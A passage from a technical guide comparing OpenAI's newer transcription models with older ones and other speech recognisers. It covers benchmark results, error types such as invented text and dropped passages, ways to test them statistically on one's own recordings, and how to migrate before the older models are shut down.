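| Cartesia Ink 2 | 62.0% | 89.5% | 90.8% |
| gpt-4o-transcribe | 59.7% | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 (live) | 59.3% | 88.0% | 90.5% |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3.5 Pro | 30.3% | 77.1% | 94.5% |

"Words right" is 100% minus the WER. By that measure, gpt-4o-transcribe was clearly better than GPT-Live-Transcribe, but it got every value right in 24 fewer clips. At roughly 145 words per clip, GPT-Live-Transcribe made eight or nine word errors and gpt-4o-transcribe about six. Most words in a clip aren't part of any value, and a larger share of GPT-Live-Transcribe's errors were in those words, where they don't affect the value scores.

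One of Vals AI's examples shows how a mostly accurate transcript can fail. A speaker reads about 100 words on a returned parcel, including four values such as a web address and a serial number. GPT-4o's transcript gets about 96% of the words right, if each value counts as one word, but it gets three of the four values wrong. It has "lakeroot" for "Lakeroute" in the web address, "RMA-WROMG" for "RMA-WRONG", and SN-KHR-2001 for the serial number SN-K8R-2001.

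WER ignores punctuation, so it can also miss errors that change a value. If someone dictates "double dash dry dash run", the transcript should contain the command option `--dry-run`. A model that writes "dry run" has both words right, but the computer would not recognise the option.

### Where GPT-Live-Transcribe still fails

In Vals AI's test, GPT-Live-Transcribe got every date, price, percentage, measurement and phone number right. It was much weaker on values that depend on exact spelling or symbols:

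| Type of value | GPT-Live-Transcribe | gpt-4o-transcribe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Postal address | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| Web address | 62.9% | 53.2% |
| File path (the location of a file on a computer) | 66.7% | 64.7% |
| Command | 76.0% | 46.0% |
| Email address | 78.5% | 66.2% |
| Reference number | 94.0% | 92.7% |

GPT-Live-Transcribe got about 40 more values right than gpt-4o-transcribe, and 29 of those were commands, email addresses or web addresses. That is a big improvement for software developers who dictate commands. A company that ships parcels would gain less, because GPT-Live-Transcribe got only 22 of 40 postal addresses right, two fewer than the older model. The live version of Deepgram Nova-3 got 27 right.

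Small error rates add up when a call contains several values. If errors are independent, the chance that all n values are right is

P(all right) = pⁿ

where p is the chance for each value. With p = 0.914 and an average of 4.94 values per clip, the formula gives 64%, close to the 67.7% that Vals AI measured. The measured figure is slightly higher, probably because errors tend to occur together in difficult clips. With eight values, the formula gives 49%.

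In a real call, some values are usually harder to transcribe than others. Suppose a customer gives a reference number, an email address and a postal address. At GPT-Live-Transcribe's accuracy rates, the chance that all three are right is 0.94 × 0.785 × 0.55, or about 41%. An application that takes orders by phone should repeat the email and postal addresses back to the caller.

### How firm the VoiceCodeBench result is

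Baumgartner and colleagues published results for 19 systems in September, including GPT-Transcribe. GPT-Live-Transcribe again had the most values right, but it tied with Deepgram Nova-3, which worked from finished files, for the most clips fully right, at 206 of 300 (68.7%). Vals AI had tested Nova-3 only in live mode, which explains GPT-Live-Transcribe's clearer lead in that test. ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 was three clips behind. With 300 clips, the margin of error around 68.7% extends from 63.2% to 73.7%, so these three systems are practically tied.

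GPT-Transcribe transcribed only 183 clips (61.0%) fully correctly, although it can use the complete recording. In OpenAI's own tests, it was slightly more accurate than GPT-Live-Transcribe. Baumgartner and colleagues warn against attributing such gaps to live transcription itself, since the two services can use different models and settings. Chance could also explain part of the gap on these clips. Even so, the company with the support line needs correct account numbers, so it has a reason to try GPT-Live-Transcribe before choosing the cheaper GPT-Transcribe.

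Baumgartner and colleagues also measured how well WER predicts accuracy on values, using Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two rankings. The correlation would be −1 if systems with lower WER always got more values right, and 0 if the rankings were unrelated. It was −0.28, so WER was a weak predictor of accuracy on values. AssemblyAI's Universal-3 Pro, for instance, had the lowest WER (4.3%) but ranked twelfth for accuracy on values.

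The benchmark's speakers read prepared scripts in a deliberate dictation style, so the recordings contain none of the interruptions and false starts of a phone call. The study used GPT-5.5, itself an OpenAI model, to judge whether each transcript preserved each value. Humans checked 200 of its decisions and found no mistakes, which makes serious favouritism unlikely, but they covered only the first 12 systems. Besimple AI, the startup where the researchers work, funded the study.

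Vals AI also measured how soon each live model returned text. GPT-Live-Transcribe took 2.52 seconds on average, compared with 2.17 seconds for Nova-3, 2.69 seconds for ElevenLabs' live model and 0.66 seconds for a live model from Mistral. Vals AI timed the models from the start of the audio, so these figures include the time the speaker took to say the first words. They aren't comparable with Artificial Analysis's figure of 0.13 seconds for Microsoft's model, which is timed from the end of speech. Vals AI doesn't say which delay setting it used for GPT-Live-Transcribe, and a different setting would probably change the result.

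### Why one model can score 3% and 19%

The range of figures for GPT-Transcribe is easier to understand with more tests. Several of the figures below come from Superwhisper's *OpenAI GPT Transcribe* (2026). Superwhisper makes a dictation app and sells its own cloud model, so it has an interest in how OpenAI compares with it. That interest matters less when comparing the same model's results on different recordings.

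| Recordings | Error rate of GPT-Transcribe |
| --- | --- |
| Artificial Analysis' English index | 3.3% |
| Audiobooks in English (LibriSpeech Other) | 3.3% |
| Common Voice, Australian English | 3.4% |
| VoiceCodeBench | 6.1% |
| English earnings calls (Earnings22) | 8.4% |
| Common Voice, spontaneous English | 8.6% |
| Real-World Audio Recording, nine languages | 8.98% |
| English business meetings (AMI) | 10.0% |
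| Common Voice, 22 languages | 19.27% |

Accuracy varies most by language. GPT-Transcribe has an error rate of 3.4% on Australian English from Common Voice but 19.27% on OpenAI's set of 22 languages from the same collection. Speech recognisers generally do worse in languages with less recorded speech for training. A company that serves customers in Finnish or Tamil can learn little from either figure, because the first covers only English and the second is an average across languages.

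Accuracy depends on the type of audio, even within English. GPT-Transcribe makes three times as many errors on the meetings as on the audiobooks. Audiobook readers speak clearly into a good microphone, while people in meetings interrupt each other and sit at different distances from the microphone. Other models vary too. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a word error rate of 1.6% for Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-1.5 on parliamentary speeches and 4.0% on earnings calls.

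Text normalisation, which converts both texts to a common form before errors are counted, can change a score greatly. In an example from Artificial Analysis, the reference is "Hello, I'm Dr. Smith. I have twenty-five patients today." and the model outputs "hello i am doctor smith i have 25 patients today". Without normalisation, only "have" and "patients" match exactly, which leaves seven substitutions and one insertion for nine reference words, a WER of 89%. After normalisation, the WER is zero.

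Normalisation is harder across languages. Serbian, for example, has two alphabets, so a correct transcript in Latin letters would be marked wrong on nearly every word if the reference were in Cyrillic. Microsoft left Serbian out of its FLEURS average for this reason. OpenAI hasn't described its normalisation for the Common Voice test, and a strict method could account for some of the 19.27%.

Normalisation rules that are too lenient hide mistakes. Artificial Analysis treats "UserController" and "User Controller" as equal, which is fair for a human reader, but "User Controller" would cause an error in code. Such rules can also affect a study's conclusions. In the first version of their paper, with 12 systems and a stricter way of counting word errors, Baumgartner and colleagues found a correlation of −0.73 between WER and accuracy on values. With 19 systems and better normalisation, the correlation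 weakened to −0.28.

Mistakes in the reference transcripts can make a model's error rate look higher than it is. In the original VoxPopuli transcripts, one reference has "third counties" where the speaker said "third countries", so the correct word would count as an error. Another leaves out the "Thank you" at the start of a 16-word sentence, so a perfect transcript would have two extra words and a WER of 12.5%. In February 2026, Artificial Analysis corrected the references for VoxPopuli and Earnings22 and dropped the AMI meetings because of poor transcripts. Superwhisper still uses AMI, so part of GPT-Transcribe's 10.0% WER on it may come from faulty references.

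The reported error rate also depends on how results are averaged. Suppose a test has a two-word clip and a 98-word clip, each with one error. Their error rates are 50% and about 1%, for a simple average of 25.5%. Dividing the total errors by the total words instead gives two errors in 100 words, or 2%. Microsoft averages clip error rates within each language on FLEURS, while Artificial Analysis gives longer recordings more weight so that short clips don't distort the result.

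Superwhisper's overall error rate for GPT-Transcribe, 7.8%, is a simple average over eight datasets. Two of them test vocabulary, and one of those, a version of Earnings22, has the highest error rate, 14.8%. Superwhisper reports 8.4% for ordinary Earnings22, but the vocabulary version comes from a separate run and may use different clips, so the gap doesn't show that a word list made the transcripts worse.

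The vocabulary tests give some indication of how often GPT-Transcribe hallucinates keywords. On the Earnings22 version, Superwhisper reports a recall of 90.4% and an F-score of 93.2%. If the F-score weights recall and precision equally, as is usual, precision is about 96%, so roughly four in every 100 listed terms in the transcripts were not said at that point. The other vocabulary test gives a precision of about 97%.

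A model's score can depend on which company hosts it. Artificial Analysis tested the open-source Whisper Large v3 on several hosting services, and its word error rate was 4.1% on fal.ai, 4.5% on Together AI and 10.1% on Replicate. Hosts can split long recordings differently or change settings to save computing time. The scores for GPT-Transcribe come from OpenAI's own service, so customers who use it through Microsoft's Azure may not get exactly the same accuracy.

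## Testing the models on your own recordings

In a message of eleven sentences of about the same length, a word error rate of 9% could come from one wrong word in every eleven, or from one missing sentence in an otherwise perfect transcript.

In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) use that example to argue for counting each kind of error separately. In October and early November 2026, they streamed the same audio to eleven live recognisers, including GPT-Live-Transcribe at its `low` delay setting. The audio included 106 scripted English messages from one reader, plus public recordings of other languages, noisy rooms and 107 people whispering. The researchers work for a company that makes dictation software, but they published their code and transcripts, so anyone can check the results.

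| Error | How it shows | GPT-Live-Transcribe in this test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented text | Words where nobody spoke | None on 10 clips without speech |
| Missing passages | Fluent text with a gap that readers can't see | 1.2% of words missing in a quiet room, 78% with several people talking nearby |
| Wrong names | A different name, or a wrong spelling | 9.8% of words in names wrong, against 4.3% of other words |
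| Wrong number format | "seven" instead of "7" | 45% of numbers in digits came out as words |
| Wrong language | One language missing, translated or in the wrong alphabet | One language lost in 4–7% of two-language recordings |
| Prompt text in the transcript | The description of the call appears as speech | Not tested |
| Keyword hallucination | A listed term that nobody said | Not tested |

None of these results covers GPT-Transcribe. Most other evidence on these errors comes from OpenAI's earlier models or from other companies' models, so developers can use it to decide what to test for but not to estimate how often the new models will fail.

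### Text that nobody said

This problem became well known with Whisper. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi et al., 2024) tested the model on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection for research on aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were nowhere in the audio. The researchers judged 38% of these inventions harmful, for example because they added violence. Inventions were more common for speakers with longer pauses, a symptom of aphasia.

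Later tests used audio with no speech, for which the correct transcript is empty. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, found that Whisper large-v3 wrote words on 61.9% of 42 clips of room noise, 97.0% of 600 music clips and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a lower figure for the same model, 40.3%, from an earlier study. The rate depends on which sounds are tested and what counts as invented text. If a lone full stop counts, Whisper failed on all of Zolkepli's clips.

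Mansoor and colleagues found the same fault in whisper-1, the version in OpenAI's API. It produced text for all ten of their clips without speech, mostly "you" and "Thank you for watching." GPT-Live-Transcribe produced none for any of them. That is a clear improvement, but ten clips can't rule out the fault. A model that invented text for a quarter of such clips would still have about a 6% chance of producing none for all ten.

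Recognisers also invent text while someone is speaking. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had people check the output of seven recognisers (four versions of Whisper and three Nvidia models) on 3,611 clips from earnings calls. Two annotators marked any words that matched nothing in the audio, and a third settled disagreements. Between 21% and 44% of each model's transcripts contained invented text. Those rates are far above normal because the researchers picked clips on which the models disagreed. Even transcripts with a word error rate of only 6.25% contained inventions. On average, ten stock phrases per model, such as "you", "okay" and "thank you", accounted for 55% of the inventions.

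Newer recognisers seem to invent text very rarely on ordinary speech. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) tested several built on language models and found invented text in at most 0.014% of English clips, or about one in 7,000. For clips that mix languages, the rate was between 0.3% and 1.8%. A test with a few hundred clips of clear English would therefore probably find no invented text, even if the model regularly produces it on silence or speech that mixes languages.

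Many developers try to prevent invented text by using voice activity detection to remove silence before transcription. This helps, but detectors can let noise through and remove speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) notes that Silero, a popular detector, classified only 61% of clips correctly in a collection of environmental sounds, so up to 40% of similar noise could pass as speech. Silero also removes quiet speech. When Mansoor and colleagues used it to remove silence before transcribing with Whisper, the error rate on whispered messages rose from 10.1% to 51.4%. An application that filters its audio should be tested with the filter on.

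### Prompt text in the transcript

On OpenAI's developer forum, a user of gpt-4o-transcribe posted logs in which about one second of audio produced an exact copy of the Spanish prompt, "This is a test to show the transcription bug." Others reported the same fault with Japanese, Italian and French, mostly when the audio contained no speech.

The smaller gpt-4o-mini-transcribe has the problem too. According to the thread *Transcription model gpt-4o-mini-transcribe prompt leakage*, just breathing into the microphone often makes it return the last sentence of the prompt. In *Realtime Transcription mode Leaking System Prompt*, a developer who saw this after long silences posted a log with 215 tokens of text input and only 8 of audio, so the model had almost nothing to transcribe except the prompt.

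These reports all concern earlier models. Mansoor and colleagues don't list a prompt among the settings they sent to GPT-Live-Transcribe, so its clean result on silence doesn't rule out prompt leakage. Developers can send the new models more context than before, so leakage is worth testing for. Leaked text is harder to notice than "Thank you for watching" because it fits the topic of the call. It can also put a customer's name or account number on a caption screen.

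### Missing passages

When a model drops a passage, nothing in the transcript shows that it is missing. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) tested CrisperWhisper, a variant of Whisper, on five-minute extracts of conversation from thirteen British men, recorded with good microphones in a quiet room. One transcript was missing eleven seconds of speech, or about 50 words.

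Users of gpt-4o-transcribe have reported several versions of this fault:

- In *gpt-4o-transcribe drops the end of recordings*, a developer lost the last phrase or sentence in about one of every eight short recordings.
- The thread *GPT-4o Transcribe Inconsistent with Paused Audio* describes recordings with a pause in the middle, where the model returned only the part before it or only the part after it.
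- In *Gpt-4o-transcribe truncates output after ~8-9 minutes even on short segments*, the text stopped without an error message, while whisper-1 transcribed the same files completely.

One user in *Persistent Truncation Issues with GPT-4o-Transcribe* believed that a prompt forbidding omissions had fixed the truncation. Another tried the same prompt on long recordings joined from several files and still lost the endings. Forum posts can't show how common the truncation is, and none of these are about the new models.

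GPT-Live-Transcribe's known weakness is background speech. Mansoor and colleagues tested it on audiobook sentences replayed in a room and recorded by a distant microphone. Its error rate was 8.0% in quiet, 29.0% with a television on and 85.1% with several people talking. In the last case, it left out 78% of the words and inserted only 0.5% extra. Zoom's recogniser left out 24% of the words in the same recordings. A company transcribing speech in a café or an open-plan office should test the model with background speech first.

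A program can find gaps by comparing the transcript with a reference. Mansoor and colleagues flag any run of five or more missing words, and any clip whose last three words are missing. Without a reference, a low word count is a rough sign of gaps. People usually speak well over 100 words a minute, so a 300-word transcript of ten minutes of steady talk is probably incomplete.

### Wrong names, numbers and languages

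A recogniser that gets a name right once may get it wrong the next time. In Harrington and colleagues' recordings, CrisperWhisper transcribed "Bradford" correctly 12 times out of 16 and "Leicester" 8 times out of 13. The mistakes included "Brazil" and "less time". A test should therefore include several occurrences of each important name, preferably from different speakers.

In Mansoor and colleagues' test, at least 16% of GPT-Live-Transcribe's English errors were numbers it had recognised correctly but written as words, the highest share of any system. Developers should count these cases separately from wrong digits, because a simple conversion program can fix the format but not a misrecognised number.

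The mixed-language recordings were made by joining clips in two languages with a short pause between them. GPT-Live-Transcribe did best of the eleven systems on these. Even with only English in its language setting, it lost the other language in 7% of recordings, while three systems lost it in 86–99%. Its `languages` field therefore seems to guide the model without excluding other languages. This is useful for bilingual callers, but developers can't rely on the field to keep other languages out of a transcript. The joined clips came from different speakers, so they don't show how well the model follows one person who switches language mid-sentence.

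The model can also use the wrong alphabet. Although the researchers had selected Urdu, it transcribed one of 20 Urdu clips mostly in the script used for Hindi and included some Hindi script in two others.

### Higher error rates for some speakers

*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) compared speech recognisers from Apple, Amazon, Google and IBM on English speakers from the US Pacific Northwest.

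| Speakers | Average error rate, four systems | Amazon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White American | 15% | 7% |
| African American | 20% | 9% |
| Yakama (a Native American people) | 21% | 12% |
| Mexican American | 23% | 13% |

A more accurate system doesn't necessarily have a smaller relative gap between groups. Amazon's system was the most accurate for every group, but it still made almost twice as many errors for Mexican American speakers as for white speakers.

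Both pronunciation and grammar contribute to such gaps. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026), which reviews research on dialects, describes recognisers that fail on the habitual "be" of African American English. "She be working" means that she usually works, so a recogniser that transcribes it as "she's been working" changes the meaning.

The gaps are larger for people with speech impairments. According to *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025), error rates often exceed 30% for moderate dysarthria (slurred speech) and 60% for severe cases.

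None of these studies tested the new OpenAI models. The closest evidence for GPT-Live-Transcribe comes from Mansoor and colleagues, who measured Arabic error rates of 6.6% for Egyptian speakers reading the standard language, 27.7% for Saudi dialects and 51.8% for Emirati. These figures are rough because each set had only 20 clips. Arabic dialects also have no standard spelling, so some of the errors counted may be acceptable spellings. All eleven systems did poorly on the two dialect sets, so changing supplier would probably not solve the problem.

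A low average error rate can hide speakers whom a model transcribes poorly, so it helps to check the rate for each speaker, especially the highest ones. In a test on whispered speech, a model from AssemblyAI had an average error rate of 8.1%, but its rate was at least 20% for 17 of the 107 speakers. GPT-Live-Transcribe had no speakers at or above 20% in that test.

### Collecting clips and writing references

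In its general guide, OpenAI recommends using test recordings that cover the accents, microphones and background noise the application will encounter, along with short utterances, long recordings and interrupted speech. A random sample from real traffic is better than a hand-picked one, because people tend to pick clear recordings. Testers can then add clips of rare but important cases, such as callers with a speech impairment, and report those results separately.

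The recordings should keep their silences, because trimming them can remove the part that causes a model to invent text. When Zolkepli searched public collections for clips on which a model invented text, the yield was 54.7% in a collection of YouTube audio with heavy background noise but only 0.41% in podcasts and videos that had been cut down to the speech.

Variety of speakers matters more than hours of audio. *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (2026) reports that even with a test panel of 41 speakers, many apparent improvements were smaller than the uncertainty from the choice of speakers. Those improvements rarely recurred with other people. A hundred clips from five colleagues would be a much weaker test than that panel.

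Next, someone writes down what each speaker said. They should work from the audio, without seeing any model's transcript, because reading a wrong word makes people more likely to hear it. Harrington and colleagues made their reference by correcting a machine transcript. Despite their training in phonetics, they missed several errors in the first rounds and needed several drafts. Transcribing from scratch takes four to ten times the length of the recording, so five hours of test audio takes 20 to 50 hours. OpenAI charges $1.35 to run GPT-Transcribe once on the same audio.

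The transcribers also need a rule for repetitions and false starts. In an example from *What Counts as an Error?* (2026), one model writes a stuttering speaker's words as "and I got it" and another writes them as "and i got i i got it". A magazine would want the first version and a speech therapist the second. The choice can change the score considerably. On Mansoor and colleagues' quiet recordings, GPT-Live-Transcribe's error rate was 7.3% when measured against the script but 5.0% against what the reader actually said.

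The last preparation step is to list each occurrence of the terms that matter, such as medicines, surnames, order numbers and dates, as a separate entry. Each entry needs to identify the recording and the speaker and include every acceptable form of the term, such as both "15" and "fifteen".

### The three runs

The next step is to transcribe the same clips three times, once with the old model, once with the new model alone, and once with the new model plus context, as OpenAI recommends in its migration guide.

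Suppose the support line has listed 500 terms from its test calls. The old model transcribes 415 correctly, the new model without context transcribes 432, and the new model with context transcribes 450.

| Comparison | Change | What it isolates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old model and new model alone | +17 terms | The effect of the new model |
| New model alone and with context | +18 terms | The effect of the context |
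| Old model and new model with context | +35 terms | The total effect of the switch |

If the company compared only the first and last runs, it might credit the new model with all 35 terms, when about half of the gain depends on maintaining a good keyword list. It might also fail to notice a list that made the results worse, because the total would be the same if the new model alone had gained 50 terms and the list had lost 15 of them.

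Some details can spoil the comparison:

- The old model may already have a prompt. In that case, developers need an extra run of the old model without it, or the first comparison mixes a change of model with the loss of the prompt.
- In a Realtime session, GPT-Transcribe's run without context needs a new session for each clip, or earlier turns will serve as context.
- The same model may return different text for the same audio. Running it twice without changes shows how many terms vary by chance.
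- Live audio should go out at the speed of speech, in small pieces, as it would from a microphone.

A developer can add the prompt, keywords and languages in separate runs to learn which part of the context helps. OpenAI will shut down whisper-1 and the gpt-4o transcription models on 26 February 2027, so it is a good idea to run the old model and save its transcripts before then, even if the rest of the test has to wait.

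Word error rate is a poor measure of the effect of context. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026), a preregistered test on oral-history recordings, found that context had no measurable effect on word error rate. The context may still have helped, because names and special terms are a small part of most speech. In Mansoor and colleagues' English messages, only 183 of 10,776 words belonged to names, and GPT-Live-Transcribe got about 18 of them wrong. Correcting all 18 would lower its word error rate by less than 0.2 percentage points. Counting errors in the listed terms shows such a change much more clearly.

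Context can also reduce hallucinations. In *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, adding the speaker's diagnosis cut the hallucination rate of one model, Audio Flamingo 3, from 27.9% to 2.9%.

### Clips without the listed words

To detect keyword hallucination, the test also needs clips in which nobody says the keywords, because the keywords belong in the transcript when people do say them. The developer transcribes these clips with the normal keyword list, searches the output for every listed term, and counts each match as an error.

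Testers should also run the same clips without the list. If the model writes "Celebrex" for "Celexa" in both runs, it is misrecognising the word regardless of the list. If it makes that mistake only when "Celebrex" is on the list, the hint is the likely cause.

Ordinary calls show how often this happens in normal use, and clips with similar-sounding words show how bad it can get. Some of these clips should contain an important word that is missing from the list, such as the name of a new product the company forgot to add. Huber and Waibel found this case harder. In one of their Whisper versions, irrelevant list entries raised the error rate on rare words by up to 17% when the right word was also on the list, but by up to 55% when it wasn't. Most of the additional errors were insertions.

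To test for invented text, the developer adds clips of silence, hold music, typing, breathing and traffic, and runs them with the normal prompt and keywords. The correct transcript for these clips is empty, so word error rate can't be calculated, because it divides by the number of spoken words. The developer can instead measure the share of clips that produce any words. To catch leaks of the prompt, a program can also search every transcript for runs of five or more words from it. A few clips should have speech followed by a long pause, since users of the older models saw leaks there.

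Testing only on silent clips would favor a model that leaves out real speech. In Zolkepli's study, a Whisper version trained partly on audio without speech invented words on 16.7% of the room-noise clips, compared with 61.9% for large-v3. But it recovered only 41.1% of the phrases people said, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. The test should therefore include real recordings of short phrases that a model could easily leave out, such as a caller saying only "thank you".

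If none of n clips shows an error, the true share of clips with errors is probably below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it holds with 95% confidence when n is reasonably large. With 30 error-free clips, the rate could still be 10%. It takes about 300 error-free clips to show that the rate is below 1%.

### A worked example

In the support line's test, context raised the number of correct terms from 432 to 450. To check whether that could be luck, the company compares the two transcripts of each term:

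| | Right with context | Wrong with context |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right without context | 410 | 22 |
| Wrong without context | 40 | 28 |

Context corrected 40 terms and spoiled 22. The other 438 terms had the same result both times, so they don't help to decide which setup is better. If context had no overall effect, each of the 62 changed terms would be as likely to improve as to get worse, and about 31 would go each way. McNemar's test measures how far the result is from an even split:

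χ² = (corrected − spoiled)² / (corrected + spoiled) = (40 − 22)² / 62 ≈ 5.2

If context made no difference, a value this large would occur about 2% of the time (p ≈ 0.02). An exact calculation, which treats each changed term as a coin flip, gives about 3%. By the usual 5% standard, context increased the number of correct terms.

The company still needs to read the 22 spoiled terms, because the test weights all terms equally. If context corrected the spelling of 40 surnames but replaced 22 account numbers with other customers' numbers, the company should not use context, whatever the p-value.

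Reading the errors can also reveal a common cause. For example, 15 of the 22 might come from the keyword "Premium Plus" in calls where the customer said "premium, plus" something else. Removing that keyword might prevent most of the errors and keep the 40 corrections. But the company should then retest on calls it hasn't used before. In *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, the error rate on new data was about 1.29 times the rate on the recordings the developers had used to choose their settings. The simplest precaution is to set aside half of the calls at the start and decide then what result would be good enough.

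### Many terms from one recording

McNemar's test assumes that the changed terms are independent of each other. Terms from the same call often aren't. Suppose 15 of the 40 corrections are the surname "Keane" in a single long call, and the model got all of them right because the name was on the keyword list. That is really one success, repeated 15 times. If the company counts it once, there are 26 corrections and 22 spoiled terms:

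(26 − 22)² / 48 ≈ 0.33, or p ≈ 0.56

The evidence for an improvement has disappeared, although the transcripts are the same.

The bootstrap, which treats each recording as a unit, is a better method for such data. For each recording, the company subtracts the number of spoiled terms from the number of corrected ones. A program then draws recordings at random, allowing repeats, until it has as many as in the original test, and adds up their results. It does this 2,000 times. The range of the middle 95% of the totals shows how much the overall result depends on which recordings were in the test.

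```python
import random

def interval(net, rounds=2000):
    totals = sorted(
        sum(random.choices(net, k=len(net)))
        for _ in range(rounds)
    )
    return totals[int(0.025 * rounds)], totals[int(0.975 * rounds)]
```

`net` is a list with one number for each recording, including zeros for recordings in which nothing changed. If both numbers in the result are above zero, the improvement is unlikely to depend on a few lucky recordings. If the same people appear in several recordings, the list should have one number for each speaker instead. Mansoor and colleagues compare systems similarly, resampling messages in most tests and speakers in the whispering test.

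Testing many things at once also makes false positives more likely. If you tested 20 useless keyword lists at the 5% significance level, you would expect one to pass by luck. Mansoor and colleagues corrected for this when they checked whether each system was worse at names than at other words. Six systems, including GPT-Live-Transcribe, seemed to have a real gap at first, but only Deepgram's was still clear after the correction.

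### When a person should check the text

A person should check the text against the audio whenever someone will act on an exact word and a mistake could cause serious harm. Reading the transcript alone isn't enough, because wrong words can seem plausible. Harrington and colleagues found that 26.5% of CrisperWhisper's wrong words made sense in context and resembled what the speaker had said, but changed the meaning. That is roughly three such errors per minute of speech.

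One speaker in the study said "I did look at that", but the transcript read "I didn't look at that". In a police interview, this would turn an admission into a denial. Nothing in the text looks wrong, so only someone who listens to the recording can find the mistake. The recogniser also supplied words for 57 of 69 passages that the researchers could not make out. A careful human transcriber would mark these as unintelligible, which matters if a court relies on the transcript.

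In medicine, the critical details are drug names, doses and negations. More than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers told the Associated Press that Whisper, which is used in hospitals, had invented passages, some of them whole sentences long (Fortune, 2024). A clinician should check each medicine and dose against the recording before entering it in the patient's file, and ask the patient again if the recording is unclear.

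People can miss errors in a transcript even when they listen to the recording. In a pilot study that Harrington and colleagues describe, fewer than half of the reviewers corrected wrong place names and pronouns, although the audio was good. A safer way to check a crucial sentence is to play it to someone who hasn't seen the transcript, have them write down what they hear, and compare the two versions.

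Summaries make checking even harder. The British probation service uses Justice Transcribe to transcribe and summarise meetings, and Harrington and colleagues warn that staff may check only the summary. If the transcript has lost a "not", the summary can repeat the mistake without the surrounding words that might have raised doubts.

The new models give no confidence scores to show which parts of a transcript need checking. A company with too many support calls to check in full could instead transcribe each call with two different recognisers and have people check the places where the transcripts differ. Barański and colleagues used disagreement in this way to find difficult clips. But different recognisers can make the same mistake. In their study, thirteen invented phrases, including "thank you", appeared in the output of all seven models. Someone therefore still needs to check a police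 statement or a prescription against the audio, even where two models agree, and the organisation has to keep the recording for as long as that check may be needed.

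## Replacing OpenAI's older transcription models

The older OpenAI models that would be the baseline in such a test stop working on 26 February 2027. OpenAI announced this on 26 August 2026, exactly six months ahead, the minimum notice it promises for generally available models. Until then they are "deprecated", meaning they still work but have an end date.

| Model or endpoint | Shutdown | OpenAI's recommended replacement | What the replacement lacks |
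| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `gpt-4o-mini-transcribe-2025-03-20` | 20 January 2027 | `gpt-4o-mini-transcribe-2025-12-15` | A future: it shuts down 37 days later |
| `whisper-1` | 26 February 2027 | GPT-Transcribe or GPT-Live-Transcribe | Timestamps, subtitle files |
| `gpt-4o-transcribe` | 26 February 2027 | The same two | Log probabilities |
| `gpt-4o-mini-transcribe`, including the December 2025 version | 26 February 2027 | The same two | Log probabilities |
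| `gpt-4o-transcribe-diarize` | 26 February 2027 | The same two | Speaker labels, segment times |
| `/v1/audio/translations` | 26 February 2027 | `/v1/realtime/translations` | File uploads |

On 1 December, OpenAI's file transcription guide still gave the February date. A program can watch for changes by requesting `GET /v1/models` and reading each model's optional `shutdown_date` field. This is safer than relying on outside lists. For example, endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, which volunteers can edit, gives 20 January for GPT-4o Mini Transcribe as a whole, but that date applies only to the March 2025 version.

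OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity so they can keep using a model after its shutdown. It publishes no price and doesn't promise this for any particular model, so developers can't count on it. GPT-Realtime-Whisper, the live model from May, has no shutdown date yet, but OpenAI no longer recommends it for new work.

### How OpenAI's advice changed

On 28 July, OpenAI told developers in its migration guide to keep using whisper-1 for subtitle files, gpt-4o-transcribe-diarize for speaker labels, and the translation endpoint for turning foreign speech into English. On 26 August, it gave all three an end date.

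OpenAI's general guide changed in the same way. Before the notice, OpenAI recommended the old models for these "specialized" capabilities. OpenAI now lists them only for existing integrations and warns that "changing only the model ID doesn't preserve every capability."

On 20 July, OpenAI announced in *Deprecations* that it would shut down the March 2025 version of gpt-4o-mini-transcribe, and recommended the December 2025 version instead. Five weeks later, it deprecated the December version as well.

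A "recommended replacement" is the model OpenAI wants customers to move to, and it may lack features of the model it replaces. For example, neither of the two models OpenAI recommends in place of gpt-4o-transcribe-diarize can label speakers.

### Changing the request

Suppose a company makes training videos and gets its subtitles from whisper-1. Its old request might look like this:

```python
subtitles = client.audio.transcriptions.create(
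    model="whisper-1",
    file=soundtrack,
    language="en",
    prompt="Brewster X2, descaler, portafilter",
    response_format="srt",
)
```

The reply is a finished subtitle file that the program can save as it is. The new request goes to the same endpoint:

```python
result = client.audio.transcriptions.create(
    model="gpt-transcribe",
    file=soundtrack,
    prompt="A training video about servicing a coffee machine.",
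    response_format="json",
    extra_body={
        "keywords": ["Brewster X2", "descaler", "portafilter"],
        "languages": ["en"],
    },
)
text = result.text
found = result.model_dump().get("languages") or []
codes = [entry["code"] for entry in found]
```

The list of terms now goes in `keywords` instead of `prompt`, and `languages` has replaced `language`. The response is now JSON with plain text and a list of detected languages, but no timestamps.

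Several leftovers from the old program can break the new one:

- The program still sends `language` along with `languages`.
- It still asks for `srt`, `vtt`, `verbose_json` or `text`. GPT-Transcribe returns only JSON.
- It reads the first detected language without checking that there is one. An empty list is a valid answer, and the transcript may be perfectly good.
- It copies an old prompt into `keywords` as a single block instead of giving each term its own entry.
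- In a live session, it leaves one of OpenAI's turn detectors switched on, which GPT-Live-Transcribe doesn't support.

Some programs also filter out bad text using values that whisper-1 returns for each segment. OpenAI's technical reference, *Audio*, lists three: the average log probability, the probability that nobody spoke, and the compression ratio. A compression ratio above 2.4 is suspicious because repetitive text compresses unusually well. GPT-Transcribe returns none of these values, so a filter built on them needs a substitute.

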